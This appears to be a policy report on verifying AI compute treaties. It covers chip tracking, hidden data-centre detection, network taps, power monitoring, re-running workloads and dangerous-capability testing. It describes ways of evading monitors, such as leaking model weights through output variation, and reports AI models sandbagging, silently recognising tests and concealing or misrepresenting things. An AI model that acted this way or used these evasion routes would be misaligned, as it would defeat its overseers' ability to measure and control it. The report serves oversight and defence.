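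Inspectors also have to check that the chips they count are real. In a 2026 case, US prosecutors charged three men with links to the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and, ideally, using a chip's key to verify its identity.

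Video has a similar weakness, because an operator could replace the camera feed with AI-generated footage. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a certain rack or hold up a code.

In a customer check, the exporter finds out before the sale who owns and runs the buyer and compares the names with government blacklists. These checks depend on up-to-date company records, and a well-funded buyer can set up a convincing front. They also don't prevent a legitimate owner from renting its chips to someone else for remote use, which location checks would also miss. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

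The US Congress may soon make some of these checks compulsory. Legislators are considering three chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, including the Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, that the company could meet the requirements.

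However, the bill would not give an international agency what it needs. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits over location checks, and that owners could move chips if they knew when auditors were coming. The passage Rehman quotes also applies only to chips that go to foreign countries or change hands there. China would be unlikely to accept a register that left out chips that stay in the United States.

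### Searching for hidden sites

Satellite images are the main way to find an unregistered data centre, and they require no cooperation from the host state. Analysts can recognise a data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat and typically needs an array of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with this much cooling looks unusual.

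Cooling equipment stops being a distinctive sign as sites get smaller. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, a data centre can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. At 100, it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program by Joshua Clymer that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test images and missed every one below. They therefore treat 10 megawatts as the limit of reliable detection. This limit is rough because it is based on only four missed sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Drones and aircraft produce sharper pictures, but they too show only the outside of a building, and the host state can close its airspace to them.

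Electricity records are another clue. Most businesses use less power at night, while a data centre draws nearly the same amount around the clock, as do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is few enough to examine one by one. Above 0.1 megawatts there are 10,000 to 30,000, among millions of other customers with similar power use. The agency would need access to electricity companies' records, and a government could keep a data centre out of those records by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more. Ansari adds that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use.

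Combining methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If satellites would find half of all hidden sites and power records would find half, and the two were independent, together they would find three quarters. But a determined government would choose a hiding place that defeats both. Wasil and colleagues mention putting the data centre inside a power plant, where neither the cooling nor the missing electricity would look strange, or building it underground and releasing the heat into a lake or the sea. Vibration sensors might detect an underground site, but only if someone placed them nearby, so inspectors could use them to confirm a suspicion about a particular site but not to search a whole country.

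Insiders can reveal undeclared sites that sensors would miss. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch received $83 million after the company agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million to settle the case. An AI agency might have no fines to share, in which case member states would have to fund its rewards. Witnesses would also need a safe way out of the country, since their own government might be the violator. Regular private interviews would let AI staff talk to the agency without having to seek it out. Small sites are hard to find this way too, because fewer people know about them.

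Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the agency could use these methods together to find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody were trying to hide them. They cannot rule out that a government could hide sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### What a hidden 10-megawatt site could do

Suppose a government hides a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, each running at about 40 per cent of peak speed, as in the earlier example, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The site would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days, 10²⁵ in 29 days and 10²⁴ in about 3 days.

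Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set limits on training. These four, all from 2025, are Scher and colleagues' draft treaty on superintelligence, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Limit | Proposal | Time for the hidden site to reach it |
|---|---|---|
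| 10²² FLOP, monitoring above this | Scher and colleagues | 42 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model, ban above this | Scher and colleagues | 7 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, ban above this | Scher and colleagues | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, ban above this | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, licence above this | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, ban above this | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Nearly 8 years |

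A single site of this size would therefore be little threat to a ban on training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, but it could break a ban set at 10²⁴ FLOP more than a hundred times a year. In a month, it could match the training compute of the most powerful models of 2024, which Wasil and colleagues put at around 10²⁵ FLOP. It could not keep up with the largest developers, whose training runs have grown a great deal since. But its operators could instead take a stolen or open-weight model, remove the safeguards in a few hours, and run copies of it for the rest of the year.

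Some proposals also regulate much smaller sites. Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for any cluster capable of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s at peak speed, and Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s. Satellites cannot find sites this small, so these rules would depend almost entirely on the register and on informants.

The 10,000 figure will change. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. At 700 watts each, 10,000 actual H100s would therefore need 14 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt site would hold about 7,000. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, and Scher and Thiergart cite improvement by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a site just below the limit could do four times as much computing in three years, while satellites would still detect the same amount of heat.

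### Smaller and more scattered training runs

Critics argue that hardware registers will become obsolete as AI training needs less compute. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years and 10²⁴ in about four. After four years, the hidden site could train in about 3 days a model that now takes it 290 days. Scher and Thiergart also expected progress to speed up once AI systems did more of the research.

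Developers can also spread a training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would use about 6 megawatts, which is as much as 5,500 American homes use and well below what satellites can reliably find. Together, the sites could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 290 days, or in a little over a year if spreading the work made it 30 per cent less efficient. That penalty is only an illustration, but Scher and Thiergart think a government set on cheating would accept it. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those are small models, so this does not yet show the method would work for the largest ones.

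Scher and Thiergart reply that the agency should track chips rather than data centres. If 100,000 chips go missing from the register, the count is the same whether they are in one building or twenty. Tracking chips would also spare the agency many pointless and sensitive visits, since most data centres, including those that run governments' classified networks, do little or no AI work. They also argue that better algorithms help everyone, so whoever has the most chips should still be able to build the most capable models. This last argument works for a rule about the most advanced AI, but not for one about a fixed danger, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon, because each year more people could build a model with that ability.

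The reply is convincing for chips registered at the factory, but less so for the 20 million already sold. If the agency could track all new chips, the hidden stock could not grow, and the agency would have to search for it only once, when states joined the agreement. But the hidden stock would not shrink quickly either. One American computing centre replaced only about 0.45 per cent of its Nvidia chips a year because of faults, according to a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite. Gaming processors are another gap, because millions of people own them and registering private computers would be very intrusive. Scher and Thiergart think informants or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone trying to pool large numbers of them.

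Waiting for better technology would make undeclared chips and data centres harder to find. Ansari cites an estimate that chips with built-in governance controls, such as tamper-resistant meters, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, compute needs would fall at least 400-fold in that time. Chip manufacturing might also be less concentrated by then. An agency would have to search for every unregistered chip sold before it began work, so it would do better to start with factory records, inspections and signal-delay checks, which are ready or nearly ready.

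## Checking what a declared data centre is running

A register can show where the chips are but not what they are computing, so the agency would ask each operator for a list of its computing jobs and then check whether the list is accurate. The simplest check would be to read everything on the servers, but few developers would allow this because the servers hold their model weights, training data and customers' messages.

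Most proposals deal with this through hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, changing one letter of the file produces a completely different one, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. An operator can give the agency the hash of a record today and keep the record itself. If the agency asks about the record next year, the operator has to produce a file with the same hash, which an edited record wouldn't have. A computer in a sealed room can then examine the file and report to the agency only whether it passed.

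A hash stops an operator from changing its account of what it ran, but that account may have been false from the start. To check it, the agency would need evidence from the chips, the network cables or the power supply, or from rerunning the computation.

| Method | What goes in | What the agency gets | Who has to trust what | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records signed by the chip | The server's software, model and activity readings | A signed statement of what ran | The agency trusts the chip's maker | Software checks exist; tamper-resistant activity records do not |
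| Network taps | A copy of the data on the cables | Hashes of the traffic | Both sides trust simple optical parts and the guards on the building | A design that uses existing types of parts |
| Power sensors | Electric current or power | An estimate of how much work ran, or what kind | The agency trusts its own sensor and its reference data | Experiments on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
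| Re-running a sample | Inputs, outputs, weights and settings of the chosen jobs | A match or a mismatch | Each side trusts its own computer in the sealed room | Companies are building pilots |

### Adding up the computing

Before using any of these methods, the agency can check whether the declared jobs add up. Take 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, as in the earlier examples. Thirty days contain 2.592 million seconds, so the site's total is:

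10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose the declared jobs come to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. About 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 13 per cent of the total, would then be unaccounted for. That is enough to hide a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban.

The difference could also come from an error in the estimate. The agency can count chips and seconds exactly, but the figure of 4 × 10¹⁴ assumes that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a share known as utilisation. If they averaged 34.7 per cent, the site did exactly the work it declared. Breakdowns alone might explain most of the difference. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. The example site runs for 7.2 million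 chip-hours, so it would have about 144 failures. If each one stopped the whole job for half an hour, the site would lose 72 hours, or 10 per cent of the month.

How precise does the estimate have to be? Suppose the agency is willing to raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest months and wants to catch 95 per cent of hidden runs of a certain size. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error σ, it should set the alarm at a gap of 1.645σ. A hidden run of size D then has to exceed that threshold by another 1.645σ for the agency to catch it 95 per cent of the time:

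D ≥ 1.645σ + 1.645σ ≈ 3.3σ

For the gap in the example, σ can be at most 4 per cent of the site's total. The agency would have to know the average utilisation to within about 1.6 percentage points.

| Size of the hidden run | Largest σ at a site with 10,000 chips | Largest σ at a site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.3% | 0.03% |

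A forbidden run is therefore easiest to miss at the largest sites, where it is a tiny share of the total. Watching for more months would not help much if the error is systematic, since an agency that overestimates utilisation in January will probably do so again in February. False alarms are also a problem, since a monthly rate of 5 per cent across 1,000 data centres means 50 a month.

This kind of accounting would work well against a crude lie, such as leaving half the site's work off the list. To catch subtler lies, the agency needs better evidence of what the chips did than an assumed average.

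### Records signed by the chip

Some AI servers can already prove which software they are running, through remote attestation. When the server starts, a security processor hashes the software as it loads. The agency sends a random number, and the security processor signs it together with the hashes, using the same kind of built-in secret key as the location check. The agency checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of approved software. Because the random number is new each time, the operator can't reuse an old answer. If the server also hashes the model weights as it loads them, the agency can learn which model is running without seeing the weights.

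This establishes what the server loaded, but not how long it worked or on what. For that, the agency would want the chip's activity readings, such as its power use, temperature and clock speed. They are quite informative when the operator is honest. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, cites a study by Rahman and Tajdari that used readings from nine types of chip to identify training with 98 per cent accuracy. However, the operator controls the software that collects the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that it could invent them, or replay the readings of a permitted job while a hidden one ran. A chip that signed its own readings in a protected circuit would solve this, but such protected monitoring does not yet exist, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026),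 in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

The political difficulty may last longer than the technical one. A signature proves something only to those who trust the chip's maker. China would have to accept statements signed by American chips in American data centres, and the United States would have to do the same for Chinese ones. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever prove a complex chip free of sabotage. Researchers have built a hidden flaw into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, and such a flaw is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple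 chips.

Cankaya's argument is a good reason not to make a treaty between rivals depend on signed records. The records would still be useful within an alliance, or as a supplement to evidence from other sources.

### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. Stock exchanges use taps to keep timed records of trading, and telephone companies use them for court-ordered surveillance. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that operators can add taps to existing data centres without replacing the AI chips.

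The design by Cankaya and colleagues, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, would put taps on every cable between a computing cluster and the outside world. It works as follows:

1. A gateway device receives each packet of data that enters or leaves. It overwrites the parts of the packet's address label that could carry a secret message and sends packets on to a fixed timetable, so that their timing can't carry one either.
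2. The device hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the agency.
3. A glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the agency. The operator recalculates the hashes to make sure that nothing else is leaving.
4. The operator stores the traffic itself. The agency later picks hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed computer for checking.

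Neither side has to trust the other's processors. The device needs random numbers for the overwriting, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these are fused strands of glass that an inspector can examine under a microscope.

Inspectors need to check relatively few records, however heavy the traffic. By the formula for random inspections, if 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

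These taps would not stop a hidden training run, but they would make it hard to get the resulting model out of the building, because the declared jobs would not explain the traffic that carried it. Cankaya and colleagues identify one large remaining leak, which they estimate at 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one). A language model's answers vary slightly for technical reasons, and checkers have to tolerate this variation, so an operator could hide data in it. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that every chip is fully busy and the operator controls every answer. Exact re-running would largely close the leak.

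The design also requires that data have no other way out of the building, so someone would have to guard against hidden radio links, signals on the power lines and staff with portable drives. Cankaya and colleagues leave this to others, although it may be the hardest part to arrange in a country that does not want inspectors.

Taps between the chips would give more direct evidence of a hidden training run. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results, while a finished model can run on a much smaller group. But this internal traffic is far heavier than the traffic at the edge, and consists of large tables of numbers that mean little on their own. Cankaya thinks the agency would probably have to record random samples of it. For inference, he would place the taps around groups of a few hundred chips, so that the heavy traffic stayed inside each group and the taps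 recorded mainly the text going in and out. For training, the taps might have to go around the entire cluster.

An agency could limit this traffic instead of recording it. If the links between small groups of chips are slow enough, the groups can still serve finished models but cannot train a large one together. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits separated training from inference. Such limits would suit a site that had promised to do no training, but would be no use at a site permitted to train.

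Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few months' pay for a small team of engineers. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have already cleaned up packets at the higher speed, so closing the gap looks like ordinary engineering work. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the British hardware company Amodo, compares ways of hashing traffic on ordinary processors and on specialised network cards.

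### Sensors on the power supply

Every calculation uses energy, and the agency can measure that energy with its own meter, outside the chips and beyond the operator's control. The readings could help the agency determine how much computing took place and what kind it was.

Electricity use is a poor measure of how much computation a data centre has done, because the energy needed per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this on an Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020. Across number formats and types of data, each operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Even within one common format, the figure varied by a factor of two.

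They then calculated the largest amount of hidden computing that a power reading could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at peak speed in the declared format. The 10,000 chips in the accounting example could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days at peak speed. If their results carried over to that site, the hidden amounts would be:

| What the agency knows | Hidden work, as a share of peak capacity | At the example site |
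|---|---|---|
| The power reading and the declared number format, in the worst case | 116% | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| The same, but only what the experimenters actually managed to hide | 41% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Much more, including the chip's clock speed and the type of hidden work | 5.9% | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |

The worst case exceeds 100 per cent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than the declared kind. The figure in the last row is the most favourable to the agency, but it is still about as large as the unexplained gap of 1.4 × 10²⁴. It also assumes that the agency can re-run the declared work and observe the clock speed, which nobody can yet do reliably from outside the chip. These figures come from one model of chip, and Kimpson and colleagues did not extend them to a whole data centre. Still, they suggest that if an operator is trying to cheat, a power meter will not achieve the 4 per cent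 precision that the accounting needs.

Power measurements are much better at revealing the kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200, a more recent Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million readings per second, while the chip trained or ran 17 open-weight models or did one of 25 other activities, including idling. They trained a classifier on recordings of some of the models and tested it on recordings of others. It distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. The easiest part of training to recognise was the step that updates the weights, which inference does not have. Accuracy fell only slightly when they kept one reading in 256, so an agency could use a cheaper sensor.

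A monitor that labels each five-second period with 97 per cent accuracy would still produce about 500 wrong labels per chip per day, because a day contains 17,280 such periods. A usable monitor therefore has to combine evidence over time.

Kimpson tested such a monitor in November 2026, also on one H200. Inspectors first record the chip's current while it runs its declared jobs, and software learns what those jobs look like, so the method doesn't need examples of forbidden work. The software then scores each five-second stretch of current by how unusual it is and raises an alarm when three of five successive overlapping stretches score too high. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current, including a test day on which he hid short bursts of training inside declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 bursts that he scored, the shortest of which lasted 5.1 seconds, with a median delay of 3.0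 seconds.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran inference for only about 28 minutes. It raised no false alarms during inference, but with so little data the true rate during inference could be as high as about six an hour. Some disguises make workloads harder to detect in experiments of this kind, and Kimpson's method depends on an honest reference recording.

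He therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and spread it over several days. In one check, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of ordinary inference from other days as suspicious when its references came from a single session. Inspectors should also occasionally run a job they know to be training, to confirm that the monitor still reacts. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, since the monitor also reacted to harmless non-AI work that was not on the list.

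Kimpson's experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, about 6,000 times fewer than the trillion-weight model in the earlier example. The example site has 10,000 chips. If each had its own sensor and produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the agency would receive more than 1,100 an hour. Since a large training run needs many chips at once, the agency could ignore isolated alarms and react only when hundreds of chips triggered them together. That seems promising, but Kimpson's experiment could not test it. An operator that served dozens of models would also need a reference recording for every kind of job, and nobody knows how quickly that burden would grow.

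A single meter for the whole site would avoid most of these alarms. During a large training run, the chips all calculate and then all exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm that needs only two readings a second. In simulations, it found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Over a full day, it still caught at least 87 per cent of runs that used the most effective disguise tested. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to produce an equally good model, which might deter a cheat more than the risk of detection. But none of the power data came from a real data centre, and any other load with a similar rhythm would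 also set off the detector.

Operators may object to the more detailed sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp cite researchers who used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and even the weights of a neural network. An agency that recorded current ten million times per second might therefore collect the secrets it had promised not to see, though the slower meters should reveal far less.

### Re-running a sample of the work

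The strongest evidence that an operator did what it declared comes from repeating the work and getting the same answer. Cankaya describes how rivals could do this without handing over secrets. The agency picks hashes of recorded traffic at random and sends them over a one-way data cable into a sealed room inside the operator's data centre. The operator supplies the matching data, the model and the exact settings. Three computers then check the hashes and repeat the job. One is trusted by the operator, one is trusted by the agency, and one is provided by a third party. If all three outputs match, the computers release a short result that both sides can see, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

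The computers that make the comparison can be small and simple, even though the work needs powerful AI chips that neither side fully trusts. The simple computer gives a powerful chip the job's inputs but withholds the operator's declared answer, so a rigged chip can't copy the answer and has to do the calculation.

A failed check can mean several things. If the operator can't produce a file that matches the hash, the operator has failed outright. If the repeated computation gives a different result, either the declaration was false or there was a technical fault. If the three computers produce different results, they release nothing and the parties investigate. Cankaya leaves the investigation to negotiators, but a treaty would need a clear procedure, because an operator could otherwise dismiss every mismatch as a glitch.

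Small discrepancies will occur because computers round numbers as they add them, so chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. Even a tiny difference can change a word in a model's answer. Cankaya and colleagues point to recent progress on this problem, including open-source software from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that makes a large model's calculations repeat exactly with little loss of speed. The operator would have to log details such as which requests the chips processed together, and the agency would need identical hardware or an exact simulation of it.

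Re-running inference takes much less computing than re-running training. A chatbot's answer takes seconds to repeat, but a training run is a single calculation that can last for months. The agency would have to check it in segments, each starting from a saved copy of the model. Suppose the operator in the example saves a copy every hour for 30 days and has falsified a tenth of the record. The agency needs to check about 29 random segments to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. Each segment took 10,000 chips one hour, so a checking cluster of 1,000 chips would need 290 hours, or about 12 days, to re-run all 29.

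Saving a copy every minute would cut this to around five hours, but at two terabytes each, the copies would fill 86,000 terabytes of storage instead of 1,400. A checking cluster of 1,000 chips is also a tenth the size of the site it checks, while Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of what the monitored hardware costs, and ideally less than 1 per cent. It is therefore more practical to start by checking inference, even though many proposed treaties focus mostly on training.

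Re-running confirms that the declared jobs were real, but it can't show that nothing else ran. To check for other work, the agency could fill a server's spare memory with random data, leaving no room for another job, and then demand pieces of that data at unpredictable moments. A server can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, while fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds, so a late response suggests that the operator has moved the data to make space. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours. Cankaya knows of no one who has shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

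Re-running a job also makes the power meter more useful, because the agency learns how much energy the job should have used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham estimate that this would cut the hidden work a meter could miss from 116 to 34 per cent of peak capacity. The agency would again need to know the chip's clock speed, without which the figure stays near 100 per cent.

### Pilots on working servers

In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Two companies are now trying to combine some of these methods on real servers. Both have described their plans but have not yet reported any measurements.

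Amodo is building a system on a rack of H200s that combines network taps with re-running. Its partner in the field, Lucid Computing, is fitting equipment to two eight-chip H100 servers at a government-funded research institute in Europe that uses its cluster for everyday work. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* sets out an 18-month project to check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they have loaded. An added circuit board starts before the rest of the server, checks the server's software and signs its power readings. The processors sign a statement about the loaded model. Another computer in the cluster compares these records with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt, without keeping a copy of the traffic.

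The institute decides how to attack the system and does not show Lucid the test plan in advance. They have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. This independent testing is probably the most valuable part of the project, because the people who build a security system are poorly placed to find its weaknesses.

One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10 per cent. At the example site, that would put the month's total between 9.3 and 11.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against the 9 × 10²⁴ declared. The agency would know that some computation was undeclared, but the amount could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the agency could not tell whether it exceeded a limit of 10²⁴. The target also applies only to benchmark jobs, not to an operator that is trying to distort the measurement.

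Lucid does not present its system as ready for a treaty. It cites a progress report by Amodo that grades several necessary parts as "not on track", including the security of the re-running computers, proof that technicians have installed the taps correctly, and physical security. Attack testing of the re-running method has not begun. Lucid considers scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips an unsolved problem, and expects the hardest part to be the number of devices to install and check.

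## Testing the model itself

Even from a perfect check of a data centre, the agency would learn only which model is running there. Inspectors have to test the model to find out what it can do, and how much they learn depends on how much access the developer gives them.

Inspectors can learn little from reading the numbers in a model's weight file, so they load the weights onto chips, give the model tasks and record what it does. With deeper access, they can also measure the calculations inside the model, or change the weights and see how its behaviour changes.

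Suppose a treaty requires extra security for any model that can take over a small company's computer network without human help, and the agency suspects that a developer's unreleased model can do this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has already built a suitable test, a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

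### What each level of access can settle

| Access | What it could settle about the suspected model | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | That the model has the ability, if it completes the attack | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Safeguards removed | Whether a cooperative version of the model succeeds with the inspectors' tools | Whether better tools or more attempts would succeed |
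| Fine-tuning | Whether a little extra training brings the skill out | Whether more training would |
| Weights and internal activity | Whether there are signs that the model is holding back | Whether inspectors have read those signs correctly |
| Training data and documents | What the developer taught the model, and what its own tests found | Whether the records are complete, and what else the model learned |
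| Staff testimony | Which abilities to test for | Whether staff are right, and candid |

The public interface is the least useful level of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that safeguards can hide what a model can do, and that limits on the number of requests may leave testers with too few results. Testing through the public interface also comes too late, because the model is already on sale. But if the model does complete the attack, inspectors need no further access to prove that it can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats such a success as conclusive.

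Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. For the next level of access, developers switch the classifiers off and supply a version of the model that rarely refuses. OpenAI did some of this before it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, giving AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a near-final version of the model and another with fewer refusals on hacking tasks. According to the system card, the developer's report on its tests of a model, GPT-5.5 took over The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten. AISI later put the figure at three out of ten.

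Either figure would confirm the agency's suspicion, at least for weakly protected companies. The simulated network has no active defences, and the attacker starts with a foothold inside it. GPT-5.5 failed a separate test on a simulated industrial control system.

If the model fails to break in, inspectors can fine-tune it on examples of successful break-ins. If a skill appears after a few hours of training, the model probably had most of it already, and anyone who stole the weights could train the model the same way. The treaty would have to limit how much training inspectors can use, because enough of it would teach the model a new skill.

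Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning in the same category as access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word. Inspectors can use these probabilities to study rare outputs. If a model writes a certain piece of attack code once in 10,000 tries, inspectors would need about 30,000 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, they can instead calculate how likely the model is to write it, but only if they already have the code.

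Inspectors with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), cites Anthropic's finding that the written reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview mentioned a possible test in 0.8 per cent of cases, while the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised a test in 6.5 per cent. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also removed passages about being tested from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate at which o3 concealed or misrepresented things then rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. If the suspected model failed The Last Ones while showing such signs, inspectors should give the failure less weight. The signs would not be proof, however, because methods for reading a model's internal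 activity are still unreliable.

Documents could show how much hacking material the training data contained and what the developer's own testers found. A developer that filtered out this material might argue that its model therefore cannot break into networks. The filtering would be useful evidence, but not enough by itself. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering training data worked well in open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning could sometimes undo the effect.

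Testimony is often the easiest evidence to get. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes how Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who use a model every day may well notice things that tests miss, but these 16 worked for the company whose model was under review. An agency would do better to use testimony to decide which tests to run than to accept it as a substitute for testing.

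### Why a failed test proves little

A suspected model that succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts at The Last Ones would still fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. By the formula for random inspections, the agency would need 29 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. If the success rate were 1 per cent, it would need about 300.

A success rate of 1 per cent could still be dangerous, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt cost $100 in computing, a successful attack would cost $10,000 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends considering the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

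More attempts do not help if the test is set up badly. Testers cap the number of tokens per attempt to control costs. When AISI raised the cap on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the higher cap. Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier work to help the model keep track of it. An inspector whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model's ability on those tasks.

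Good testing also takes time, and outside testers rarely get much. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They think that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. The blogger miclchen lists eight days for work on GPT-5.5 by SecureBio, a biosecurity group, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

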